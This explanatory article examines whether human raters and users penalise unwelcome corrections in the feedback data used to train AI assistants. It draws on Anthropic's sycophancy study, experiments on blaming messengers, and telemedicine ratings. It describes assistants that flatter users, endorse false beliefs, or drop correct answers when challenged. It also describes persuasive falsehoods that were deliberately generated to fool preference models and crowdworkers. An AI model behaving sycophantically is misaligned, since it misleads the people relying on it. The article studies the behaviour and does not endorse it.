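# How human raters and users penalise bearers of bad news in feedback data

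## What feedback data records, and what counts as a penalty for bad news

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn how to answer partly from people's judgements of earlier answers. Paid raters choose the better of two drafts, and ordinary users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Developers use these judgements to train the assistant to give more answers like the ones people rated highly. The assistant can pick up the judges' habits, and one human habit is to dislike the bearer of bad news. Raters and users may mark an answer down for telling someone that a belief is mistaken, a poem is dull or a product does not exist, even if the answer is good in other ways.

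Rating data tends to favour agreement with the user, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using data collected by the AI company Anthropic. This is different from a penalty for bad news, and telling the two apart requires attention to what the data contains and who supplied it.

### From one question to a trained assistant

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will clear up their flu and asks for help writing to the doctor to request some. The belief is false because antibiotics act on bacteria, and a virus causes flu. The assistant drafts two answers. One goes along with the belief and gives the user a polite request for antibiotics. The other explains that antibiotics do nothing against flu and offers a message asking the doctor what would help. A rater reads both and picks one.

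Each entry in the dataset is a preference comparison, made up of the prompt, the answer the rater chose and the one they rejected. A rater might choose an answer that agrees with a false belief about antibiotics because they share the belief, because the answer did the job more directly, or because the other answer sounded like a lecture. The entry would look the same in each case. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a rater may reward confidence even in a wrong answer. The strength of the rater's preference is often lost too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind Anthropic's dataset, Bai, Jones and colleagues let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer, then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. A few projects do record raters'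 reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of some 233,000 comparisons, 44% of which include raters' written explanations.

The developer next trains a preference model, which many papers call a reward model. This is a language model with an altered last layer, so that it puts out a single number, a score, for any prompt and answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

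P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = score of A − score of B

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If the agreeing answer about flu scores 1.2 and the correcting answer 0.8, the gap is 0.4 and the formula gives the agreeing answer about a 60% chance of winning. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probabilities.

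Fitting a preference model means estimating the answers' scores from people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the developer adjusts the model until it makes the observed choices as probable as possible. If 60 out of 100 raters chose the agreeing answer, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores would be the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.4. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) still treats this as the typical way to train such models.

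Hardly any prompt gets 100 raters, however. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with comparison data on about 33,000 prompts. Each rater ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A preference model trained on such data has to learn what chosen answers have in common across thousands of unrelated questions, then apply it to questions that no rater saw. If answers that agree with the user are chosen more often, the model may also give higher scores to agreeing answers about tax or gardening.

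Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the step that changes the assistant. The assistant answers new prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for departing from the starting model limits how far the assistant can change to raise its score. People don't have to read any of these answers. In the flu example, the agreeing answer scores 1.2 and the correction 0.8, so training pushes the assistant towards agreeing, even though four in ten raters preferred the correction.

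Best-of-N, a simpler use of the same scores, draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. With N set to 4, the assistant writes four replies to the flu question and the user sees the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the assistant's weights.

Developers now combine human preferences with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The weight on each signal shapes the result, so raters' fondness for agreement need not decide how the finished assistant behaves. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data in the training text, though these judgements can come from AI systems as well as from people.

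### Whose judgement the data holds

The InstructGPT raters mostly judged other people's prompts. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them requests that its customers had submitted (plus some that the contractors wrote themselves), and asked them to infer what the writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess could be wrong. A contractor who reads the flu question is not the person being corrected, so the correction does not hurt their pride. They may still choose the agreeing answer because they think the user would like it better. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same correction could be rated quite differently at the two stages.

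In author-coupled rating, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Anthropic's raters worked this way. They typed a message, saw two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from there. Bai and colleagues told them that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest reply, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, also has people judge answers to their own prompts, but doesn't pay them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

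Coupling matters because the person who holds the false belief also judges the correction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that a rater may favour the answer that matches their own view, which under author-coupling is often the view in the prompt. But raters may not hold the views in the prompts they write. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, describe Anthropic's paid raters as playing a simulated user, and someone paid to type a question about flu may neither have flu nor believe that antibiotics treat it. Community Alignment is partly coupled. Its paid raters chose among four answers to each prompt. The first prompt in a conversation was sometimes set for them and sometimes their own, and every later prompt was their own.

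Live user signals come from ordinary use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, lists thumbs up and down, heart reactions, whether the user goes on chatting, the mood of the next message and whether the user comes back the next day. The stakes are real, since the person rating advice about flu is the person who has it. But users usually see only one answer, so a thumbs down doesn't show how another answer would have done, and many users leave no rating at all. Users also often press a button before finding out whether the advice was any good. OpenAI shows some ChatGPT users two answers side by side, so the person who asked the question compares the answers during ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may train its models on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding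 tool Codex, subject to users' settings. The document does not specify whether these interactions include thumbs.

### The penalty and the kinds of bad news

The bad-news penalty is the drop in an answer's rating, or in its chance of being chosen, caused by unwelcome content when its other qualities are equal. If two answers of equal merit should each be chosen half the time, but the one with unwelcome content is chosen only 40% of the time, the penalty is ten percentage points, or a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.4.

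Several quite different things can be unwelcome:

| Kind of bad news | What the user brings | The unwelcome answer | The easy alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of a fact | A belief that antibiotics cure flu | Antibiotics do not act on viruses | "Here is your message to the doctor" |
| Criticism of work | A short story, about to go to a magazine | The ending does not work yet | "It's ready to send" |
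| Moral blame | An account of reading a partner's private messages | That was a breach of trust | "Anyone would have done the same" |
| An unfavourable fact about the world | A budget and a shortlist of laptops | None of these products fits | "The second one is close enough" |
| An admission of not knowing | A question about a family heirloom | "I don't know" | A confident guess |

From here on, a "correction" is an answer that tells the user that a belief or judgement they have stated, or a piece of work, is wrong or flawed. Factual correction and criticism of work qualify, and so does moral blame when the user has defended what they did. The laptop shopper and the owner of the heirloom may have stated no view for the assistant to agree with. The risk in their cases is that the assistant will stretch the truth or make something up. A study that only counts how often raters reward agreement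 will miss both cases.

The kinds of bad news also differ in how easily anyone can check whether it was right. A medical reference settles the flu question, but the quality of a story is partly a matter of taste, and blame depends on moral views, which differ between people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues allow for this by adding labels besides true and false for users' claims that experts dispute, claims that rest on faith or values, and private experiences that nobody else can check.

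Low ratings for admissions of ignorance are hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues give a test item in which someone asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other gives a fluent explanation with subtle errors. Bai and colleagues count the first reply as better, and it is plainly more honest, but it contains almost no information. A rater who marks it down may be punishing candour, or may just want an answer. An assistant that says "I don't know" about something it could easily have worked out deserves the low mark.

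### Why agreement alone proves nothing

Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user when the facts or the situation call for correction or criticism. Shapira and colleagues measure only the endorsement of a false belief that the prompt conveys, while OpenAI also includes fuelling a user's anger and urging impulsive actions. Under any of these definitions, sycophancy is the assistant's behaviour, while the bad-news penalty is in how people rate it. Either can occur without the other. An assistant might pick up flattery from the text it first learned from, and a penalty in the ratings might do no harm if another training signal outweighs it.

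Agreeing with a user is sycophantic only when the agreement is unwarranted, and often it is warranted. Suppose 1,000 users each state a belief, and 800 of them are right. Raters who care only about truth will choose the agreeing answer 800 times. Anyone who counted only agreement would see a four-to-one preference for it, even though these raters don't penalise bad news at all. Evidence of a penalty has to come from the 200 cases where the user is wrong, so someone must first establish which users are right.

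Corrections tend to differ from agreeing answers in tone and detail as well as in verdict. In the flu example, the agreeing answer gives the user exactly the message they asked for, while the correcting answer spends half its length on viruses and may sound brisk. A rater who likes warm, complete answers would pick the agreeing one even if the bad news didn't bother them, so a fair test has to match the two answers for tone and detail.

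When a user's belief is false, an answer that agrees with it is also false, so researchers cannot compare an agreeing and a disagreeing answer that are equally true. They can instead show the same answer to users with different beliefs. For example, they can show an explanation that antibiotics do not act on viruses to people who have just said that antibiotics do and to people who have just said that they don't. A lower rating from the first group looks like a penalty. Equal ratings would be harder to interpret, because the people who were wrong arguably ought to rate the explanation higher, since it tells them something new and may save them a pointless request for antibiotics.

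Researchers can't rerun the question when they work with existing ratings, but they can label each answer for truthfulness, warmth, agreement with the user and so on, then estimate how much agreement adds to the rating when the other labels stay the same. Sharma and colleagues did this. The estimate depends on how good the labels are, and the effect of a trait that nobody labelled can still be mistaken for a dislike of bad news.

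## Experiments on how people judge those who bring bad news

A dislike of bad news is hard to isolate in existing ratings. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to hear good or bad news while keeping the rest of the encounter the same. Psychologists have done this with human messengers.

### A number drawn from a hat

John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, report eleven experiments on whether people dislike those who bring bad news they didn't cause. In the first, a laboratory experiment, participants had an even chance of winning an extra $2. Warren (2019) describes the procedure in *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality*. One research assistant drew a number from a hat and handed it to a colleague, who read it out. The participant won or lost depending on whether the number was odd or even. Participants later rated how likeable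 the colleague was, and those who had lost gave lower ratings than those who had won.

The colleague had not drawn the number. Chance decided which participants lost, so the losers should have been much like the winners in other respects. The team had also registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. One possible weakness is that the colleague may have sounded different when announcing a loss. Some later experiments avoid this by asking participants to imagine a scenario, though people may react differently to imagined events than to real ones.

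In one scenario, participants imagined going to hospital for the result of a skin biopsy. One nurse told them whether they had cancer, and another scheduled a follow-up appointment. When the news was bad, participants liked the nurse who gave it less, but they didn't like the other nurse any less. A bad mood alone should have lowered both nurses' ratings. In another experiment, people also judged bearers of bad news to be less competent, and competence is closer than likeability to what raters of AI answers have to judge.

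### Why people blame the messenger

John and colleagues suggest that people dislike the messenger partly because they want to make sense of chance events. A participant who loses a random draw looks for a reason even though nobody chose the outcome, and may conclude that the messenger wanted them to lose.

The researchers tested each step of this explanation. Bad news increased people's desire to make sense of what had happened, and when the researchers heightened that desire, people disliked the bearers of bad news more. People also disliked them more when the news was surprising. Participants imagined waiting at an airport when a member of staff announced a three-hour delay. Half of them learned that flights would still leave in the scheduled order, and the rest that another plane had been given their departure slot. The second group gave the staff member particularly low ratings.

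Other participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the next day's main headline in the *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who heard from a research assistant that they had guessed wrong liked her less and thought she had been hoping they would lose.

People in these experiments both disliked and suspected the messenger, but the dislike may have caused the suspicion. The last two experiments varied the messenger's motives separately from the news, and people disliked the messenger less when they knew that the messenger meant well. Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News*, a blog post about the research, describes an assistant who would win money if the participant won. It also reports that apologising or expressing sympathy did not protect messengers. This fits the idea that suspicion leads to dislike, since an apology doesn't show what the messenger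 had hoped for. If users of AI assistants react in the same way, opening a correction with "I'm sorry" would do little for its rating. Showing how the correction helps with the user's goal, such as getting over the flu, might do more.

Someone who loses a lottery, however, has had bad luck but made no mistake, and has no grounds to dispute the number, whereas someone told that antibiotics don't cure flu is being told they are wrong. The person with flu may feel foolish, or may think the assistant is mistaken. John and colleagues found that disliking a messenger is distinct from receiving information one disagrees with. The penalty for a correction could therefore be larger or smaller than the one for a lost draw.

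Earlier research had found that people think badly of those who give them negative feedback. Warren points out that this may be justified, because a reviewer can be biased. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* is closer to the case of correction, since it examined criticism of participants' selfish decisions. When critics didn't state their intentions, participants thought criticism from a member of another group was less fair than criticism from a member of their own. When critics did state their intentions, there was no significant difference between the groups. That resembles the lottery result about motives, but a significant difference in one condition and not in the other is weak evidence that stating intentions removed the difference.

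Disliking a messenger is also different from rating a message as poor. A participant who lost the draw could resent the colleague and still accept that the number was correct. Similarly, a rater may find a correction irritating but choose it because it is right. Medicine offers a harder test, because patients rate professionals on trust and ability as well as warmth.

### Doctors with discouraging news

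Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, showed two videos to 100 patients with advanced cancer at a cancer centre in Houston. In each video, which lasted about four minutes, an actor played a doctor talking to a patient, played by an actress. The patient had already had several kinds of chemotherapy and was not a good candidate for more treatment. In the less optimistic video, the doctor told her explicitly that there were no further treatment options. In the more optimistic one, he spoke vaguely of possible future treatments if her condition improved. The doctor made five empathetic statements and used the same body language in both versions. Two actors each recorded both versions, and the researchers randomised which actor gave which message and which video came first.

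After each video, the patients rated the doctor on five scales, such as warm to cold and caring to uncaring. The ratings added up to a score from 0 (most compassionate) to 50 (least compassionate). For the first video each patient saw, the median score was 19 for the more optimistic doctor and 26 for the less optimistic one. The average scores differed by 6.9 points, a little over half a standard deviation. If the scores followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the more optimistic video would rate the doctor as more compassionate than a randomly chosen viewer of the other video would about 65% of the time.

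The message also affected how patients judged the doctor's trustworthiness and ability, which have little to do with warmth. After the more optimistic video, 63 patients rated the doctor as trustworthy and 73 thought the doctor was capable. After the less optimistic video, in which the doctor was more explicit about the patient's prospects, the numbers were 39 and 50.

Finally, the patients said which doctor they preferred, much as a rater chooses between two answers. Of the patients, 57 preferred the more optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the less optimistic one, and 21 had no preference. Among the 79 who chose, 28% picked the doctor with the worse news. If the two doctors were otherwise equally good, the bad-news penalty is 22 percentage points (50% minus 28%), or a Bradley–Terry score gap of about 0.95.

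That figure should not be applied to AI feedback, because the patients were choosing between doctors, not written answers. Their ratings also depended heavily on the order of the videos. The median score was 14 for the second doctor a patient saw and 23 for the first, a gap about as large as that between the two messages (15 and 23 across both viewings). Randomising the order stops this effect from favouring either message, but the effect shows how easily ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the news.

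The researchers told the patients that the videos did not reflect their own illness. People hearing their own prognosis might react more strongly, or might value frankness more. Tanco and colleagues add that the results could differ for patients at an earlier stage of cancer or with a doctor they have trusted for years. Before watching, the patients had shown no significant preference between optimistic and realistic messages, so people's answers about whether they want honesty may not predict how they will rate it.

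Tanco and colleagues cite a study by Weeks and colleagues of 1,193 people with advanced cancer, in which patients who knew less about their prognosis rated their own doctors' communication more highly. The study did not randomly assign doctors to be frank, so other differences between the doctors or their patients could explain the link.

### Patients who leave without antibiotics

Telemedicine, in which patients consult a doctor remotely, offers a close parallel to the flu example. Antibiotics don't work on viruses, which cause most respiratory infections, but many patients still hope for a prescription. A doctor who doesn't prescribe antibiotics may contradict a patient's belief as well as withhold something the patient wanted.

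A 2018 study by Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, covered 8,437 telemedicine visits for respiratory infections. According to Healthcare Dive, 72% of patients who received no prescription gave the visit the top rating, compared with 91% of those who received an antibiotic.

Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, looked at 47,695 rated visits to another American service. They included only upper respiratory infections and bronchitis, and left out visits where a second diagnosis might have justified antibiotics. The service also trained its doctors to explain to patients why they didn't need the drugs. The gap was much smaller there:

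| What the doctor prescribed | Top ratings, Martinez and colleagues | Top ratings, Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 92.4% |
| Another medicine | 86% | 95.6% |
| An antibiotic | 91% | 97.7% |

Patients given a cough medicine or nasal spray instead of antibiotics (the middle row) were nearly as satisfied as those given antibiotics, with a gap of only five percentage points in the first study and two in the second. Much of the difference between the top and bottom rows may therefore come from patients leaving without any medicine.

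Diagnosis also complicates the comparison. In the second study, half of the visits that led to an antibiotic prescription were for bronchitis, compared with about 5% of the visits without a prescription, and bronchitis patients tended to give higher ratings. Kambam and colleagues suggest that a more serious-sounding diagnosis may make patients feel the doctor has validated their symptoms. After adjusting for diagnosis, length of visit and other factors, they still found that the odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription.

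Kambam and colleagues doubt that the difference means much, since more than nine in ten patients gave five stars whatever they received. But one-star ratings were about 17 times as common among patients with no prescription (265 of 10,967) as among those with an antibiotic (10 of 7,074). A doctor who pays attention mainly to complaints would see a strong reason to prescribe, even though the average ratings are close. Doctors have said in surveys that fear of a poor rating contributes to unnecessary prescribing. Even so, doctors at the service Kambam and colleagues studied prescribed antibiotics at far below the published rates for telemedicine and kept their high ratings. Their training may have helped, or their patients may have been less likely to expect a prescription.

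Neither study recorded which patients wanted antibiotics, but *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of people with coughs in several countries, did. Overall, 95% were satisfied with the consultation. Patients who hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied when they didn't get them, with odds of being satisfied about 0.4 times those of other patients. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.90), and the study found no such difference for patients who merely expected antibiotics or asked for them. Still, this is close to the test needed for feedback data, because it compares how people with different wishes judged the same decision.

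### When the messenger is a machine

If people dislike messengers partly because they suspect bad motives, they might be more forgiving of a machine. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, tested this with commercial offers. When an offer was worse than expected, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if an AI made it than if a person did. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more favourably to a person. *Bad News?* attributes this to people seeing weaker intentions in an AI, which makes them less likely to think it selfish when an offer favours the seller or kind when an offer favours them.

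A later experiment, Lebrun (2025), supports the part about motives. In a simulated car purchase, 855 participants were offered a discount of 5% or 85% by a human or a robot. They saw the robot as less self-interested than the human and were less inclined to suspect a hidden drawback. This doesn't replicate the main finding, because a suspiciously generous discount is not bad news.

Other evidence points the other way. An overview of research for managers, reported by Digital Journal, concluded that people tend to react the same way to negative news from a person and from an AI. *The Feeling Skills Gap* found, in three experiments on how companies respond to poor service, that customers thought a company cared less about them when a voice AI handled the matter than when a person did. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes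 an experiment in which people read a company's press release about a crisis. On a seven-point scale, they gave an AI author an average of 4.11 for credibility and a human author 4.40. The message scored 4.38 with an AI author and 4.82 with a human one, so both the messenger and the message were rated lower when the author was an AI.

These results are hard to combine because research in this area covers robots, chatbots and algorithms, and measures responses as different as trust and actual choices (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025). How human the machine seems may also matter. Garvey and colleagues found that people attributed stronger intentions to an AI when it was made more humanlike, so a chatbot that writes in the first person and expresses concern may lose some of the forgiveness that people extend to a plainer machine.

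Even if people forgive machines more readily than they forgive other people, this may not protect corrections in feedback data. Garvey and colleagues compared an AI with a person delivering the same kind of offer, but a rater of AI answers usually compares two machine-written answers, so any allowance made for machines applies to both. The correction is still judged against an answer that gives the user better news. In randomised experiments with AI assistants, users have given lower ratings to an assistant that objected than to one that agreed.

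## Anthropic's analysis of what its raters rewarded

Much of the case that human raters teach AI assistants to flatter goes back to a study that Anthropic released in October 2023 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. For instance, when a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and changed it. All five had been trained with human feedback, so the researchers examined whether that feedback had caused the sycophancy. The models are now several generations old, but later research on the question still starts from the study's results.

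### 15,000 choices and 23 traits

The ratings came from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, in which paid raters wrote the prompts and chose between two answers. Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 of these comparisons at random and used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to label them. For each trait, such as truthfulness, empathy or authoritativeness, GPT-4 picked the answer that showed more of it or called a tie. Two of the traits concerned how well an answer matched the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, one covering those the user had stated and the other those the user had implied. The researchers reported these two together, which left 23 traits.

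They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each trait mattered when the others stayed the same. The method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but makes the score gap d a sum over the labelled traits:

d = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is 1 if answer A has more of the trait, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 for a tie. Each w is the weight of that trait. The analysis was Bayesian. It started by assuming that each weight was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive, then updated that assumption using the data. The starting assumption reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a pattern, but it also pulls the estimates towards zero, so the true effects may be somewhat larger.

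The formula used only a short list of traits, but it predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of the comparisons held back from the fitting. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time. Much higher accuracy may not be possible, because people often disagree about which answer is better. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time.

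No trait changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs had the largest effect in the main analysis. An answer that did this better than its rival, with all other traits equal, would be preferred about 56% of the time (a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.24). An authoritative tone had the next largest effect, and truthfulness was also among the traits that raters rewarded most. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different sixth of the data left out each time, and again with individual traits hidden. Matching the user's beliefs stayed near the top in all these versions, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some.

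Because the weights add up, whether a correction wins depends on what else the answer offers. In the flu example, the agreeing answer gains from agreement and the correcting one gains from truth. If agreement is worth 0.24 and truthfulness 0.16 (the truthfulness figure is invented for illustration), the agreeing answer leads by 0.08 and wins 52% of the time. If the correction is also more informative or better argued, it may well win. On these estimates, raters mildly prefer agreement, but a good correction can overcome that preference.

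### What the agreement label picked up

The estimate is imperfect evidence of a bad-news penalty because the question put to GPT-4 covered agreement with preferences as well as beliefs. A user who asks for a dinner recipe without meat has stated a preference, and raters who choose lentil stew over roast chicken are rewarding the assistant for following it. The separate label for relevance should absorb some of this effect, but probably not all. Agreement may also have had an advantage in the ranking because its figure combined two weights, while every other trait had one. The researchers combined the weights because they couldn't reliably estimate them separately.

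The analysis is also limited because nobody recorded whether the user was right. The regression relied on GPT-4 to judge which answer was more truthful. If the user is right and GPT-4 fails to notice that the disagreeing answer is false, a rater who chooses the agreeing answer because it is true will seem to have rewarded agreement. The researchers checked GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, but both models may miss the same errors. In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also labelled the users' claims in this dataset and found only a weak preference for agreement, often where agreement was appropriate.

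The result also depends on the habits of a small group. Bai and colleagues report that about 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic chose its regular raters for the quality of their writing and conversation, without checking how well they judged answers. Raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, an error they could have caught with one click. The regression shows that raters rewarded truthfulness, but probably only when they could recognise it without looking anything up.

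*ELEPHANT* (2025) gives a partial check using data from other raters. It compared the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to be indirect about what the user should do. Raters may therefore like a gentle manner without wanting the assistant to accept everything the user assumes. However, two-thirds of the requests came from a single dataset, and the comparison could have missed a small difference in framing.

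### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

A direct test needs cases where the user is known to be wrong, so Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. About half came from a published test of truthfulness and a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each case, the user stated the misconception as a belief, such as that the sun looks yellow from space, and asked what the assistant thought.

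The researchers prepared three kinds of answer. A bare correction was one line written by a person, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." An explained correction was a paragraph, written by a language model, on why the belief was false. The sycophantic answer was a paragraph arguing that the belief was true. For the belief about the sun, it claimed that filters on NASA's cameras make the sun look white.

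The sycophantic answers were unusually strong. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly and persuasively, generated 4,096 answers for each misconception, and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the explained corrections. An ordinary assistant would rarely produce such polished falsehoods, so the results show what might happen with a very capable sycophantic assistant rather than how often corrections lose to sycophantic answers in everyday use.

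To grade difficulty, the researchers asked Claude 2 whether each claim was true and sorted the claims into eight levels by the probability it gave to "true". Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so only about the top two levels contain claims that were difficult for it.

| Judge | Opponent of the sycophantic answer | Misconceptions | How often the sycophantic answer won |
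|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2's preference model | Bare correction | All | 95% |
| Claude 2's preference model | Explained correction | Hardest level | 45% |
| Crowdworkers | Explained correction | Hardest level | Just over 35% |

At easier levels, explained corrections won more often with both the preference model and the crowdworkers. The figures for the hardest level are rough because it contains only 33 misconceptions, so 45% means the sycophantic answer won about 15 times. If those 33 were a random sample of hard misconceptions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 62%.

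The researchers acknowledge that some of the hardest claims may not be misconceptions. The hardest claims include that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking and that people eat worse than they used to because of processed food. Informed people could defend either, so a judge who picks the agreeing answer has not necessarily rewarded a falsehood.

### Why the explanation made such a difference

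Both kinds of correction tell the user they are wrong, but the bare correction nearly always lost and the explained one usually won. This suggests that the preference model was not simply marking down disagreement. The bare correction seems to have lost mostly because it offers at most seven words and no reason to change one's mind, while the competing response offers a full paragraph of argument. Someone looking for a helpful answer could reasonably reject the bare correction without minding the bad news.

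Bai and colleagues had found something similar when they tested an earlier Anthropic preference model. It strongly favoured a fluent but flawed account of American elections over a reply that admitted to not knowing. The model made three confident errors on that test, and each time it preferred a thorough but misleading reply to an honest but unhelpful one.

For the flu example, this suggests that "I don't think that's right" would almost certainly score lower than a persuasive defence of antibiotics, while an explanation of how viruses differ from bacteria would have a good chance of scoring higher. Training on such scores does little to encourage curt corrections, but an assistant could still learn to correct people when it can explain why they are wrong. The danger is greatest when it can't, for example when it suspects an error but doesn't know enough to explain it.

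The explained corrections were also much longer, and preference models tend to favour length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this by having a language model rewrite answers to be wordier while keeping the rest much the same. Preference models chose the wordier version about 60% of the time. That effect is small compared with the swing from 5% to a majority in the misconception test, but the corrections in that test differed in length by far more than ordinary padding would produce. Including a long correction that explained nothing would have separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of length.

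It would have been even more useful to compare the bare correction with an equally bare agreement, such as "Yes, that sounds right to me." Neither answer would have contained any argument, so a preference for agreement would have been much closer to a pure bad-news penalty. Sharma and colleagues didn't run that comparison or show the bare corrections to people, so the 95% figure describes only a preference model, and nobody knows what human raters would have chosen.

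### What the crowdworkers were judging

Five crowdworkers compared each sycophantic answer with a correction that included an explanation, for 1,330 judgements in all. They saw the user's message and the two answers, and picked the better one. The researchers told them not to check facts elsewhere and gave them almost no other instructions.

Sharma and colleagues did this deliberately, to find out whether people without expert knowledge can supervise a model that argues well for a falsehood. On the hardest misconceptions the crowdworkers often couldn't, and a majority vote of the five reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. That is a serious problem for training on human feedback, but it differs from a dislike of bad news. The crowdworkers had not written the message being corrected, and one who chose the answer about NASA's filters may simply have believed it.

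The pattern of errors supports this reading. Crowdworkers chose the sycophantic answer more often as the claims became harder to recognise as false, whereas people who disliked corrections as such should have rejected them on easy misconceptions too. Confident writing may have added to the difficulty. The sycophantic answers were written to convince, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that an answer's assertiveness affected how many factual errors people thought it contained.

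Wounded pride can't be ruled out. Crowdworkers hold common misconceptions too, and one who thought the sun was yellow would have seen their own belief corrected. The researchers could have told the two explanations apart by asking crowdworkers beforehand which claims they believed. If people who believed a claim rejected good corrections that persuaded everyone else, that would have looked more like a penalty, though it could also have reflected honest doubt.

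Bharadwaj and colleagues later found no sign that people with nothing at stake prefer flattery. They wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical technique, and prepared two versions of an answer to each, one with extra flattery and agreement. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the flattering version about half the time, as expected if flattery made no difference. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, so replacing human raters with AI judges could strengthen the push towards flattery. The experiment didn't test sober answers that take the user's side, which is the case of most interest. Gushing praise can irritate people who would still welcome such an answer.

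### Optimising against the preference model

A preference in the ratings matters only if it changes how an assistant behaves. Sharma and colleagues measured this with three tests:

- **Feedback sycophancy** is the extent to which comments on a text become more positive when the user claims to like it and more negative when the user claims to dislike it.
- **Answer sycophancy** is the extent to which the accuracy of an answer shifts when the user tentatively suggests what the answer might be.
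- **Mimicry sycophancy** is how often the assistant repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, such as crediting Sylvia Plath with a poem by John Donne, without correcting it.

The researchers first tried best-of-N sampling, in which a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful generated up to 32 answers and Claude 2's preference model was used to pick the best one. They also tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, and during the training of an older model with a different preference model.

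| Test | Best-of-N | Training of Claude 2 | Training of the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Fell | Little change | Rose |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy rose in all three cases. This test is the closest to criticism of a user's work, where quality is partly a matter of taste and a model has the most room to say what the user wants to hear. The other two tests have a correct answer, so raters' preference for truth may have counteracted their preference for agreement. Three runs with related models are too few to establish that pattern, but it fits the regression, in which raters rewarded both agreement and truth.

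Best-of-N sampling reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but by less than it could have. The researchers made a "non-sycophantic" version of the preference model without retraining it, by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for an accurate answer regardless of their own views and the assistant agreed. This version consistently selected less sycophantic answers. The preference model could evidently distinguish sycophantic answers from accurate ones, and it gave more weight to accuracy when the user had asked for it.

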